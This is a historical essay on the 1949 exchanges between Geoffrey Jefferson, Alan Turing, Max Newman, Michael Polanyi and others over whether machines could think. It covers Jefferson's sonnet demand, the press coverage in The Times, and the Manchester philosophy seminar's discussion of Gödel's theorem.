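The joke has a serious point about who should judge. Walter had asked visitors to his demonstration for a verdict after a short look. Jefferson made the judge a real tortoise, which had good reason to look longer and knew from its own experience what tortoises do. A brief performance is poor evidence when the audience wants to believe in it, whether the machine is crawling or conversing. Gonçalves thinks the pairing of a real animal with an imitation also suggested part of the imitation game to Turing.

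However, it shows little about minds. A real tortoise would reject the toy for its smell and tin body however well the toy could think, just as it would reject most people. The general claim about hormones is stronger, but it too is about behaviour, and an engineer could meet it by giving the machine internal quantities that rise and fall and change all its responses at once. Turing's pleasure and pain inputs of 1948 were a small step in this direction. The "inexplicable" effects of hormones are no obstacle in principle either, because if nobody could explain them in 1949, nobody could yet say that a machine was unable to reproduce them.

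### The sonnet

By his last page, Jefferson had conceded that a machine could be given new tasks without rebuilding, and that a toy could pass for an animal at a demonstration. He now added that a machine might solve problems in logic, since logic and mathematics were "much the same thing". He based his objection on art and emotion instead. Most people would have thought logic a strong sign of intelligence, and Polanyi would argue in October that logic was exactly where machines fell short.

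Jefferson would accept that "machine equals brain" only when a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not because symbols happened to fall into place. The machine would also have to "know that it had written it". He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure when it succeeded or grief when its valves fused, be warmed by flattery or charmed by sex, be made miserable by its mistakes, or be angry or depressed when it failed to get what it wanted. It might signal such feelings, but he called that "an easy contrivance".

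This demand is for a machine to write a sonnet because of something it feels. Anyone can read the sonnet and judge it, but the text doesn't show whether a feeling caused it. A machine that writes a good sonnet has therefore met the first part of the demand without settling whether it has met the second.

Machines have met the first half of Jefferson's condition, writing a sonnet. When the website Artefacts of Writing asked ChatGPT for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a subject Turing had chosen in 1950, it produced fourteen rhyming lines faster than anyone could copy them out. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, later each wrote a sonnet for the website in response to the same request. The poems are conventional, full of iron limbs and testaments to human ingenuity, but Jefferson did not ask for a great sonnet, which most people could not write either.

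The poems also show that Jefferson overlooked other possibilities when he wrote as if a sonnet must come either from felt emotion or from "the chance fall of symbols". A writer can also choose words because they scan or suit the subject, and a program can select words on similar grounds whether or not it feels anything. Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, describes an early program of this sort. BRUTUS, by the computer scientists Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci, wrote stories of up to 500 words that were neither accidents nor expressions of feeling. The stories were about betrayal, which Bringsjord and Ferrucci chose because they thought they could set it out logically, unlike love, fear or regret.

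Crosthwaite says Jefferson's passage distinguishes merely processing data from consciously understanding it, which is surely right. He also says the passage set out principles that came to guide much research in artificial intelligence. That is harder to accept, since BRUTUS and most of its successors were attempts to produce the performance without the feeling.

When Jefferson required the machine to know it had written the sonnet, he probably meant that it must be aware of having written it, as a poet is, because he went straight on to pleasure and grief. In that sense, the requirement belongs with those feelings. It could also mean that the machine must be able to identify the poem as its own and explain why it chose one word over another. Questions can test that ability, and a program with a record of its work could pass.

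Jefferson dismissed signals of feeling as an easy contrivance, so no behaviour could satisfy him. His objection was reasonable as far as it went, since a programmer can easily make a machine print "I am sad", but it applies equally to a machine that denies having feelings. ChatGPT told Artefacts of Writing that as a language model it could not have personal experiences or emotions. Jefferson would have agreed, but by his own reasoning he could not have used the statement as evidence.

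Some of his contemporaries who knew far more about machines thought he was right on this point. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, a paper he read to a Christian philosophical society in November 1952, the physicist MacKay (1953) argued that a machine could in principle pass any behavioural test that people might set for a mind, but that passing would not guarantee it had one. If so, the second half of Jefferson's demand does not get easier to settle as machines improve. The medical article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* treats it as still controversial whether AI systems could develop consciousness.

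The claim that no mechanism feels could be challenged only by a well-supported theory of which physical processes produce feeling, followed by an inspection of the machine to see whether it has them. Nobody had such a theory in 1949. Jefferson could therefore say that a machine's feelings were unproven, but he had no grounds for saying that they were impossible, as he did in claiming that "no mechanism could feel".

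Jefferson could not observe the feelings of other people or animals either. Turing pressed him on other people in 1950. Jefferson had a reasonable answer about animals, though he did not spell it out. A dog has nerves and glands much like ours, so if it acts frightened, it probably is. A computer may produce the same behaviour through a different process. This makes it reasonable to demand more evidence from a machine than from a dog, but it does not show that no evidence would ever be enough.

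Jefferson also remarked that when people say wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". Turing said that a whole machine with a suitable program might think, but never that its valves did. The same distinction applies to the brain, since nobody supposes that a single nerve cell thinks.

Gonçalves reports that Turing marked two passages on his copy of the lecture, the account of Descartes and the demand for a sonnet. They do not fit together very well, because Jefferson praised Descartes's test and then asked for something it could not detect. Anyone could carry out the test by talking to the machine, and Descartes was prepared to trust the result.

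### Political dogmas and religion

On the third of the six printed pages, well before the sonnet, Jefferson gave a different kind of reason for resisting the comparison between minds and machines. He said the idea lent itself to "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and wore away religious beliefs that had been "mainstays of social conduct".

Hartree had named Nazism when he made a similar complaint in 1946. Jefferson named no party, but his London audience in June 1949 probably thought of Soviet communism. The Soviet Union had lifted its blockade of Berlin four weeks earlier, and in April Britain had signed the North Atlantic Treaty with the United States and ten other countries. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet government had backed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity, and biologists who disagreed had lost their posts. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which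 a state sets out to control what its citizens think, went on sale the day before the lecture.

He did not explain how the harm would come about. Presumably he feared that a government that regards people as machines would feel free to run them like machines, and to repair or scrap the ones that do not work. The danger is real, but many governments have treated people this way without any theory of the mind. The theory also does not lead to such treatment, since someone who believes that pain is a process in a machine still has every reason to avoid causing it.

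There is little historical evidence for the supposed connection. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a reactionary pseudo-science, while the field prospered in the United States and Britain. Soviet officials should have welcomed it if the idea of thinking machines suited communist dogma. A later dictatorship might still find a use for the idea, but to make his case Jefferson would have needed examples of people who accepted tyranny because they already believed that minds were mechanical.

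The charge that the comparison with computers erodes religion is easier to believe. A person whose faith depends on an immaterial soul may well lose it on learning that matter does the thinking. But Jefferson's own physiology would erode faith too, since he told his audience much the same thing when he set aside Descartes's soul and quoted Huxley on molecular changes. MacKay, a Christian, did not think the comparison was a threat, and argued that Christian doctrine could accept a machine that met every test of behaviour.

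Even if both charges were true, they would not show that machines cannot think. In his 1948 report Turing had set aside the religious objection as "purely emotional", and he could have said the same of these charges. They do bear on how scientists should talk to the public about machines before anyone knows what the machines can do. Hartree had been asking scientists for two and a half years to be more careful about this, and Jefferson's warning gave him support from medicine.

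The harm Jefferson had in mind would come from people who believed in mechanical minds, not from the machines themselves. He referred his readers to the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which rise up and kill almost the whole human race in Čapek's 1920 play. But he cited them only as machines built for particular jobs, while explaining Descartes's view that each mechanism serves one action.

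## The Times, Turing's reply and the public reaction, June 1949

The Times reported Jefferson's lecture on page 2 the next morning, Friday 10 June. Jefferson's title, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", had left open whether such a man would have a mind, but the newspaper headlined its report "No Mind for Mechanical Man". The lecture also covered Descartes, nerve impulses, hormones and religion, but the passage Gonçalves reproduces from the report is Jefferson's demand for a sonnet, with the list of feelings he said no mechanism could have. The sonnet was the only part of the lecture that Turing addressed in his reply.

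The Times asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply the same day. Turing had no telephone, so the newspaper sent him a telegram asking him to ring its office, and a reporter interviewed him when he did. Lyn Irvine, a literary critic and the wife of Max Newman, gave these details in a letter to a friend two weeks later. Her son William Newman, who was a boy at the time, quoted the letter in a memoir for Communications of the ACM. He introduced it by saying that Turing had attracted the newspaper's attention with a talk, but the talk was Jefferson's.

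Irvine also mentioned that her husband, Newman, had been flying back from Belfast, which may be why the newspaper spoke to Turing instead. If Newman had been available, the first public answer to Jefferson would probably have been much more cautious, judging by the letter he published a fortnight later.

### Turing's reply, 11 June

The Times printed the interview on page 4 on Saturday 11 June, in a news story about the computer. A summary reached New Zealand in time for Monday's papers. The Levin Chronicle's *Successful Experiment With Mechanical Brain* (1949), citing The Times, reported that the Manchester "brain" had taken only weeks to do a problem that people had begun in the seventeenth century and were just now finishing by hand.

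The problem was almost certainly the prototype's work on Mersenne numbers. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed the ones he believed to be prime, up to the 257th power of two, and mathematicians had been correcting his list ever since. The University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story* credits Newman with picking the subject as suitable for a computer, and says he and Turing started working towards it on the Baby in the summer of 1948.

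Sources differ about the headline. Gonçalves gave it as "Calculus to Sonnet" in 2022 and 2023 but as "The Mechanical Brain" in 2024. The 2024 version is very probably right. McCarty (2021), in *a shadow and a foretaste*, also gives "The Mechanical Brain", though as the title of a series, and The Times used it as the heading for a letter about the story on 14 June, as newspapers often do with replies. "Calculus to Sonnet" may have been a subheading.

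Turing began by saying that this was "only a foretaste of what is to come". People would need some experience with the machine before they knew what it could do, and it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities. But he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers, "and eventually compete on equal terms".

His opening sentence is now on the British £50 note, where it reads as a prophecy about computers in general. In The Times, "this" more likely referred to the machine's recent work on Mersenne's problem. McCarty wonders whether the sentence is a deliberate allusion but doesn't say to what. The obvious candidate is the New Testament letter to the Colossians, which calls the old religious observances "a shadow of things to come". But Turing was speaking by telephone, and he could have echoed the phrase without planning to,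 as could anyone who had attended chapel at an English boarding school.

Turing's forecast is more guarded than it sounds. He gave no date, though in 1946 he had told a newspaper that in thirty years people might be putting questions to a machine as easily as to a person. When he said he did not see why a machine should not compete, he meant that he knew of no obstacle, leaving Jefferson to find one. He spoke only of machines competing on equal terms, not of their overtaking people. Nor did he mention how people would feel about it, though he had written in his 1948 report that everyone who admitted the possibility found it very disagreeable.

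Turing's remark about needing experience with the machine goes against what Hartree had been telling the public since 1946, that the operator must already have thought out everything the machine will do. If that were so, experience could only teach its owners how fast and reliable it was. Turing had been using the prototype for about two months and expected to learn more than that.

Turing then said he did not think "you can even draw the line about sonnets", though he added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another ...".

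The claim about drawing the line is as serious as the forecast and follows from it, since poetry is one of the fields of the intellect, none of which is closed to machines on Turing's view. The rest is a joke, but it makes some sense. People understand a poem about grief partly because they have grieved. A machine would have had different experiences, so its best work might not move human readers. On this reading, the comparison was unfair to the machine, and Turing had already asked for "fair play" for machines in 1947.

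Turing's joke is a weak answer to Jefferson. Jefferson had asked for a sonnet that came from feelings, and a machine that appreciates poetry would already have something like the feelings he denied it, so Turing was assuming the point in dispute. The joke would not work as a test either, since nobody could trust the second machine's verdict without first knowing whether that machine could think. Jefferson had made a similar joke in his lecture when he let a real tortoise judge the toy one. Both men supposed that the best judge of a thing is another of its kind, and each used the idea to support his own side. Turing had probably not seen the tortoise passage, so the similarity is most likely a coincidence.

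Gonçalves reads the remark as satire, in which Turing imitated other people's language to expose their vices or stupidity. The recollections of Denis Williams, a mathematician who had been at King's College, Cambridge, with Turing, suggest a milder reading. He remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", and that Turing liked to bring an over-serious discussion down to earth with a quick turn of phrase. This reading seems to better fit a reply to a reporter who had just asked him about machines and sonnets.

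Turing finished with the laboratory's plans, which the reporter paraphrased. He said that the university was really interested in investigating the possibilities of machines for their own sake. Its research would aim to find out how much intellectual activity a machine could manage, and "to what extent it could think for itself". Hartree had expressed the fear in the same newspaper in 1946 that laymen would believe a computer could think for itself. Turing was now presenting that idea as a subject for research, though the wording may have been the reporter's.

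This statement accurately described what Turing himself wanted to do, but he had no authority to make it the university's policy, and readers of The Times could not have known that. Unlike his forecast and his joke, it committed his employers. Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, says that it was at odds with anything Newman or Williams would have said. That is surely true of Williams, who disliked even the word "memory" for a part of his machine. It is less clear for Newman, who put a rather similar question in print himself before the end of the month.

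At midnight on Friday, before most readers had seen the story, a sub-editor from a local newspaper rang the Newmans to ask for an article. Irvine called what followed "a wretched weekend". By Sunday her husband was getting gruff, and when he asked a newspaper reporter what he wanted, the man replied, "Only to photograph your brain."

Irvine wrote of "the fantastic remarks attributed to Alan Turing", as if he might not have made them. She thought him "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters". She wrote that he stammered badly when he was nervous or puzzled, and that the published story had come as a great shock to him. The reporter may well have tidied up what he heard, so the wording may not be exactly Turing's. The substance is reliable enough, because Turing had said much the same to the London Mathematical Society in 1947 and in his 1948 report. Presumably he was shocked to see a telephone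 conversation printed as an announcement.

### The letters of 14 June

On Tuesday 14 June The Times published a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey in Somerset who wrote on philosophy. He urged "responsible scientists" to "be quick to dissociate themselves" from Turing's programme. He also wanted everyone who regarded human beings as free persons to ask how far Turing's opinions were shared, or "may come to be shared, by the rulers of our country".

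Trethowan's appeal to free persons suggests he reasoned that if people's thoughts are the workings of a mechanism, nobody really chooses anything, and a government that believes this has no reason to respect its citizens' choices. Jefferson had hinted at something similar a few days before, in words that probably made his audience think of the Soviet Union, but Trethowan was worried about Britain.

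He had some reason to object, because public money was paying for much of Britain's work on computers and the deputy director of one laboratory had just told The Times that the research was about thinking machines. It was reasonable to ask who had decided that. But Turing had said nothing about free will or government. The call for scientists to dissociate themselves is weaker, because Turing's forecast would be just as likely to come true if every other scientist in Britain disowned it.

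Trethowan then wrote that even "our dialectical materialists" would feel they had to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". Dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of communism, treats the mind as a product of matter, so its followers had less reason than most people to object to a thinking machine.

The Erewhonians come from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872 about a country that has destroyed its machines. One of its professors had argued that machines were evolving far faster than people and would one day be to people what people are to animals. His countrymen were so alarmed that they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. The professor thought machines were gaining ground because more and more people spent their lives tending them. He expected them to rule strictly but to look after people,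 because they would depend on human labour. By writing of "hostility", Trethowan made the danger cruder than it is in the novel, where the professor did not think the machines would need to hate anyone.

Trethowan, one of Turing's critics, was the first to bring hostile machines into this exchange. Turing had spoken only of competition, and Jefferson had mentioned Čapek's robots but not the murders they commit. Turing's 1948 report, which Trethowan cannot have read, had already compared thinking machines to a species that might supersede mankind, so Trethowan did not give Turing the idea that machines might surpass people. But he did publicly link Butler's novel to Turing before Turing had cited it anywhere.

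Trethowan seems to have been arguing that anyone who accepts thinking machines must also accept machines with wills of their own, and that this should put people off the whole idea. He probably did not expect machines to revolt. The link between thinking and having a will needs an argument, because a machine that can solve problems or write verse does not obviously have to want anything. If thinking does require a will, that is a reason to be careful about building such machines, and the caution makes sense only if they are possible.

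The Times also printed a letter from Newman on 14 June, according to the endnotes to Jonathan Swinton's *Alan Turing's Manchester* (2019). Newman must have sent it before he could have read Trethowan's, so he was responding to Saturday's story and to the reporters at his door. Irvine wrote that he was "trying to clear things up". Gonçalves connects her remark with Newman's letter in the British Medical Journal, but the dates rule this out. Irvine wrote on 24 June, the day before that issue of the journal appeared, and she dated her husband's letter to the week after the report in The Times.

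The university had also noticed the publicity. Swinton's notes record that the Vice-Chancellor's book of press cuttings began to include coverage of the Manchester computer on 14 June.

Some coverage focused on the machine's speed rather than on whether it could think. The narrator of a newsreel, which the University of Manchester lists as BBC News (1948) but Swinton dates to 1949, told viewers who "urgently" wished to know whether 2 to the power 127, minus one, was a prime number that an electronic brain in Manchester could tell them in 25 minutes, compared with six months for a human brain. Hartree would have approved of the emphasis on speed but not of the word "brain". Setting up the machine for a problem of this kind took a week, and the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number is prime.

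### The British Medical Journal, 25 June

The British Medical Journal published Jefferson's lecture on Saturday 25 June, together with an editorial called "Mind, Machine, and Man" and a letter from Newman. The editorial misnamed Turing as "A. W. Turing" and described him as one of the mathematicians in charge of the Manchester "mechanical brain". It reported his view that a machine could perhaps write a sonnet, though appreciating it might take a second machine, and added that "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

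The journal's paraphrase spoiled Turing's joke. He had said that another machine would appreciate the sonnet better than people would, but the journal wrote that people might not appreciate it at all, which makes the sonnet sound like gibberish. After that it was easy to treat the whole remark as a joke, including the claim that nobody could draw a line at sonnets. Turing certainly meant that claim seriously. He had been defending a more general version of it for over two years, and in his 1950 paper he imagined a machine answering questions about a sonnet it had written.

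Gonçalves reports that the editorial's writer, like Trethowan, treated *Erewhon* as a warning and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Turing had been joking, since a joke would have given his colleagues nothing to disown. If his research really did call for a warning from Butler, it deserved a proper answer. The writer may have felt, as Jefferson did, that the idea was wrong but would do harm if the public believed it. That position is consistent, but it differs from that of the professor in Butler's novel, who feared machines themselves rather than what people believed about them.

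Newman's letter was much calmer. Because it came out in the same issue as the lecture, he had either seen Jefferson's text in advance or was relying on the newspapers. He pointed out that digital computers could deal with many different kinds of problem. He suggested asking whether machines could imitate anything at all "that can be called 'thought'", and how much of it, rather than starting with the disputed question of whether they could imitate all kinds of thought, "logical, poetical, reflective". He thought the most promising line was "to work within mathematics itself".

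Jefferson needed only one exception, such as a sonnet written from emotion, to refute the claim that machines can imitate every kind of thought. That exception would not refute Newman's claim that machines can imitate some thought. One good example would be enough to establish that claim, and Newman had a computer on which to look for it. His question also allowed the answer to be a matter of degree, so even a modest result would be worth having.

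Gonçalves reads the letter as a sign of how far Newman stood from Turing, who drew no line between some thought and all of it. That description fits Turing's forecast, which covers every field of the intellect, but it fits less well with what he told the reporter about research. Turing wanted to find the degree of intellectual activity a machine was capable of, and Newman wanted to know how much thought a machine could imitate, which is nearly the same question. They differed over what they were willing to predict before the work was done, and over where to start. Newman wanted to start with mathematics, while Turing had let a reporter draw him into talking about poetry.

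Newman's plan was unlikely to change Jefferson's mind, however. In the lecture, printed a few pages earlier in the same issue, Jefferson had already conceded that machines might do logic, which he hardly distinguished from mathematics. Newman would therefore have learned a great deal from a success in mathematics, but Jefferson could have accepted every result the machine produced and still denied that any of it was thought.

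## The Manchester philosophy seminar, October and December 1949

On Thursday 27 October 1949 Turing met his critics face to face at the university's philosophy seminar. The discussion, on "the mind and the computing machine", ran over two sessions, the second starting at 6.40 in the evening. Jefferson came, but Polanyi now led the attack. He argued from mathematical logic, Turing and Newman's own subject, that a mind can do things no machine can. He relied on a theorem that Turing had learned from Newman's lectures in 1935, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

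### The meeting and its minutes

Historians differ about who called the meeting. Jonathan Swinton, in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, says Emmet "pulled together" the seminar, while Gonçalves says Emmet and Polanyi invited the others and describes Polanyi as a joint chairman. Probably Emmet convened it and Polanyi supplied the topic. It was her department's seminar, and she set out the questions for discussion after the break. Polanyi had finished his paper by 13 September and sent it to Newman and Turing several weeks before the meeting.

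Two more mathematicians attended: Maurice Bartlett, the professor of mathematical statistics, and Bernhard Neumann, a lecturer. Jefferson and Young spoke about the brain. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi: Can the Mind Be Represented by a Machine?*, supposes that Emmet and Polanyi were the only professional philosophers there. But Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, also lists Wolfe Mays, and a member of the philosophy department took the notes. Williams, who had built the computer, was absent. Swinton does not know whether Emmet left him out or he chose not to come.

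The minutes also name a "Hewell (?)" from ICI's research staff, whom Blum could not identify. No document confirms it, but he may have been Jules Bogue, the ICI manager who wrote the Christmas card about the December evening. Bogue's middle name was Yule, which a note-taker could easily have heard as Hewell. The minutes also link one of Hewell's remarks to a theory of memory by Warren McCulloch, to whom Bogue sent the card.

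Dots replace the speaker's name in six places in the minutes, and some of the wording is plainly wrong. In Copeland's edition, *The Mind and the Computing Machine* by Turing and others, Turing says that a machine "may be bad with incompatibles". The Chicago copy has "bed", probably a slip for "fed". Elsewhere, Polanyi appears to confuse two kinds of rules while insisting in the same sentence that they are quite different. Blum suggests that the note-taker left out a name and that Polanyi was accusing Turing of the confusion. The argument makes more sense with both corrections.

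### Polanyi's opening paper

Polanyi called his paper "Can the mind be represented by a machine?" Blum published it from the Chicago copy, which has comments in another person's handwriting. He compared the handwriting with Turing's manuscripts and thinks the comments could be Turing's. That is plausible because Turing had received the paper in advance, though Newman had received it too.

Polanyi began by treating a computing machine as equivalent to a formal logical procedure, which handles symbols by exact rules. He knew that real machines break down and real rules can be ambiguous, so he asked his readers to imagine a machine that never fails and rules that are always clear. Someone put a question mark beside this sentence in his text.

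Because of this assumption, Polanyi's argument covers only machines that output nothing but proved statements. It leaves out the fallible kind of machine that Turing had been defending since 1947. A computer can run its program perfectly and still reach false conclusions if it is programmed to guess.

Polanyi based his main argument on a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had announced in 1930. Roughly, the theorem is that every formal system for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Polanyi held that people can see the truth of such a statement by reflecting on their own reasoning, and he called the argument "conclusive".

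Polanyi found the same power of reflection in the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language cannot contain a word for "true" that applies to all its own sentences. Otherwise it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. To discuss the truth of sentences in one language, a logician needs a richer one, called a metalanguage. "Our minds however are not similarly limited", Polanyi wrote. The annotator replied, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

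The annotator was right. The English sentence "This sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction. People avoid such contradictions by separating talk about the world from talk about sentences, much as logicians do with metalanguages, and a machine can do the same.

Polanyi then turned to law, where reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the law strictly, without discretion. They failed because a system of interpretations grew up around the codes. Polanyi quoted Immanuel Kant's explanation of why this must happen. If we used a second rule to decide whether a case falls under the first, we would need a third to apply the second, so at some point somebody has to judge without a rule. Kant said that this talent "cannot be taught, but must be practised", and Polanyi concluded that nobody could build it into a machine.

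Kant was right that rules cannot go on explaining other rules for ever, but a computer can carry out an instruction without a further rule, because its engineers build the circuits so that each instruction sets off a particular action. The learning machine in Turing's 1948 report would also acquire abilities through practice. Polanyi's argument is strong against a machine that holds only a complete legal code, but much weaker against one that learns from cases.

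He made a similar claim about science. Scientists accept some conclusions from experience and reject others, and he said that no formal criteria separate the two. He argued that anyone who trusts the accepted conclusions must therefore believe in a faculty that a machine cannot have. But he showed only that nobody had stated such criteria, not that none existed, and Turing pointed this out later in the evening.

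Polanyi ended by denying "mechanical determinism". He wrote that the brain cannot determine the mind if it works as a machine, and that if it does determine the mind, it must obey laws that nobody had yet been able to conceive. Jefferson had claimed only that nerves are more complicated than valves. Polanyi's conclusion went further, because it would require either a mind partly independent of the brain or a new kind of physics, and it depended on whether Gödel's theorem could support it.

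### Gödel sentences and the machine that adds them

A formal system has axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. Suppose a system F can do ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which let him express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. He constructed a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

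If F contained a proof of G, then G would be false and F would have proved a false statement, which contradicts our assumption. So F contains no proof of G, and since G is true exactly when F contains no proof of it, G is true. F cannot prove the opposite of G either, because the opposite is false. F therefore leaves G undecided, although anyone who trusts F can see that G is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas said in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in Oxford in 1959, that people feel "there must be a catch in it somewhere", but that all the work in the theorem goes into showing that there is none.

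The natural remedy is to add G to F as a new axiom. The enlarged system, F1, proves G in one line. But F1 is also a formal system that proves only true statements, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own, G1, and the process starts again:

- F1 = F + G
- F2 = F1 + G1
- F3 = F2 + G2, and so on without end.

Polanyi took this endless process as his example of what only a mind can do. He wrote that "by its very nature" it could not be formalised. The annotator underlined this claim and wrote that the process could not be formalised "in the same language", but that "we can formalize the meta-language".

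Newman gave the same answer at the seminar. He said a machine can produce the Gödel sentences because they come from a definite rule. A program for this would take a system's axioms and rules as input and write an arithmetical formula meaning "this number is the code of a proof in the system". It would use that formula to construct the system's Gödel sentence, add the sentence to the axioms and start again with the longer list. Gödel's proof gives the method for each step, and none requires insight.

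According to the minutes, Turing stressed that a universal machine can turn itself into any other machine. This answers the possible objection that each enlarged system needs a new machine, because one computer can work first as F and then as F1 by adding to its own instructions.

This answers Polanyi's example, but the machine still has a limit. A fixed program generates everything the machine would ever prove if it ran forever, using F, F1, F2 and all the later systems. The whole collection is therefore itself a formal system, which logicians might call Fω, and it has a Gödel sentence that the machine will never prove. A programmer can tell the machine to add that sentence and carry on, but the improved program will have its own Gödel sentence, so no single program of this kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.

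Turing knew this better than anyone in the room, because in 1939 he had published a long paper about it, "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals". Ordinals continue counting past infinity, with ω coming after all the whole numbers, then ω + 1, and so on. Turing asked what happens if a logician keeps enlarging a system in stages numbered by ordinals. A machine can follow such a plan only if each infinite stage has a finite description, called a notation. Turing proved that if every whole number has a certain property, and a machine can check that property for any given number, then some notation leads to a proof of this fact by stage ω + 1.

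This is less of a triumph for the machine than it looks, because someone has to choose the notation. The same ordinal has many notations, and they lead to different systems. The notation that gives the proof is correct only if the statement is true, so anyone who could recognise it as correct would already have the answer. No machine can pick out the correct notations in every case.

In the 1939 paper, Turing called what the mathematician must supply here "intuition" and distinguished it from "ingenuity", which arranges the steps of a proof. He wrote that before Gödel some people had hoped to replace all intuition in mathematics with a finite set of rules. Blum thinks Polanyi had this passage in mind when he appealed to Gödel. It gives Polanyi some support, since Turing himself had described, ten years before the seminar, a step in mathematics that no fixed rules cover.

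But Turing had not said that people always take this step correctly, and Polanyi's argument needed something close to that. F itself can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. We add only our confidence that F is consistent, and we can see that G is true only if that confidence is justified. People have been wrong about this. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which the German logician Gottlob Frege had meant to base arithmetic. A machine could also be programmed to adopt new axioms on trust, and it would sometimes be wrong. Gödel's theorem therefore shows a limit on machines that never err, but it does not show that people lack the same limit.

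Polanyi eventually gave up the example he had offered in 1949 of something only a mind could do. In his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, in a passage Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that Turing had shown how to devise a machine that constructs an endless series of Gödel sentences and asserts them as new axioms. In a footnote, he cited Turing's communication to the 1949 seminar and said the 1939 paper had foreshadowed it. He now classed the process as routine and allowed that a machine could perform any art "to the extent to which the rules of the art can be specified".

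The minutes record the reply as Newman's, not Turing's. Polanyi may have confused the two men after nine years, or the note-taker may have missed what Turing said. Blum found a single page in Polanyi's papers with "Turing" written on it in Polanyi's handwriting. It concerns machines that test whether other machines will go on printing digits forever. Turing had proved in 1936 that no machine can do this in every case. The page could be part of the missing communication, in which case Turing himself brought up a limit of machines.

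In the next sentence of the book, Polanyi says that a machine can play a routine game of chess. Gonçalves concludes from this that Turing was still using chess as his example in October 1949. The inference is weak, because Polanyi does not attribute the example to Turing and chess does not appear in the minutes.

Newman said that logic could not settle the larger question. He said that the case against thinking machines had to rest on a belief that they cannot do anything "radically new", which people should investigate by experiment. Blum reads this as a concession that they cannot, but it seems more likely that Newman was pointing out to Polanyi what the case depended on. Newman added that the interesting question was whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper. That is a much harder test than generating Gödel sentences, because Gödel had to invent the coding and see what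 it was good for. It also brought the discussion back to Hartree's objection that a machine does only what somebody has already thought out.

### What the physiologists could offer

Young complained that none of his collaboration with mathematicians had helped him ask the right questions. He said that nobody knew what to measure in the brain, and that physiologists, unlike engineers, start with a system they did not make. Newman proposed studying a calculating machine as if nobody knew its design, then applying whatever methods worked to the brain. Someone pointed out that an investigator could send impulses into a machine and watch the result, as physiologists did with nerves.

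The group spent much of the evening discussing the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Jefferson thought it too crude to be much use. He said that surgeons got no better trace from an exposed brain than from one inside the skull, that blood sugar and many other things affected the result, and that the trace stopped if a man had to multiply 13 by 17. Young defended the method because it recorded large groups of cells together, and he suggested comparing people or animals. Hewell said that he could tell from the trace which stage of a fit a patient had reached.

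The participants knew even less about memory. Young reported that an octopus normally remembered a simple trick for eight to ten days, but for only five or six minutes after an experimenter cut out one centre of cells. This suggested that particular cells hold memories, and Newman asked whether the brain might store electric charges as the Manchester computer did. Hewell thought the brain worked differently. Jefferson said that nobody knew where memories were stored, and that patients kept theirs after surgeons had removed part of the brain. Young then said that memory seemed to be stored in the whole brain rather than in any particular part, which is hard to reconcile with the octopus result he had reported.

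Newman advised starting with a hypothesis that was "obviously wrong" but simple, as the first atomic theorists had done when they treated atoms as billiard balls. Young and Jefferson agreed. Polanyi asked how anyone could model seeing in depth. Two eyes supply slightly different images, but he doubted that describing this would yield the experience of depth. Newman replied that a model deals with what can be measured and leaves out the rest, which did not answer Polanyi's question.

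The physiologists gave neither side much help. Jefferson had said in June that anyone who likened the brain to a computer must show the likeness in brains, but four months later he and Young could not agree on how to look for it. The physiologists also knew so little about how the brain worked that it was hard for Jefferson to insist it did something a machine could not.

### Purpose, choice and contradiction

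One of Emmet's questions after the break was whether anyone could "put a purpose into a machine". Turing said that trial and error could do this, and defined purpose as the "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". He probably had in mind something like the training scheme of his 1948 report, with the machine reusing whatever had brought it nearer its goal. Later, when discussing choice, he said that random behaviour could become regular once some tendency began to prevail.

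In a 2000 article that Blum quotes, Mays objected that such a device has a purpose only because a person programmed it in. This is true of the goal, but the programmer need not know how the machine will reach it. Turing's definition covers the pursuit of a goal but does not specify where the goal comes from. As far as the minutes show, nobody asked what would happen if a machine pursued something that people did not want. The October minutes contain no discussion of machines overtaking people or taking control.

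Turing's liveliest exchange with Jefferson was about contradictions. Turing said that a machine given incompatible statements could have a mechanism for tracing a contradiction back to what had led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine and asked whether human beings did this kind of thing. "Yes – mathematicians", Turing replied, and someone murmured, "are mathematicians human beings?"

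Jefferson had a point, since most people hold some contradictory beliefs and never look for the fault. But Turing needed only to show that some people do look for it, and he did so himself. Blum finds it odd that Jefferson, a brain surgeon, credited the mind with less intelligence than Turing credited to a machine.

His remark also bears on Polanyi's argument, although nobody seems to have noticed. In ordinary logic a contradiction lets one prove anything, so a machine that carried on after finding one would be useless. A machine that withdraws an axiom can recover, but the statements it accepts no longer form a growing list of theorems, because it may later reject some of them. Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to a list that can be revised in this way, even if a fixed program produces it.

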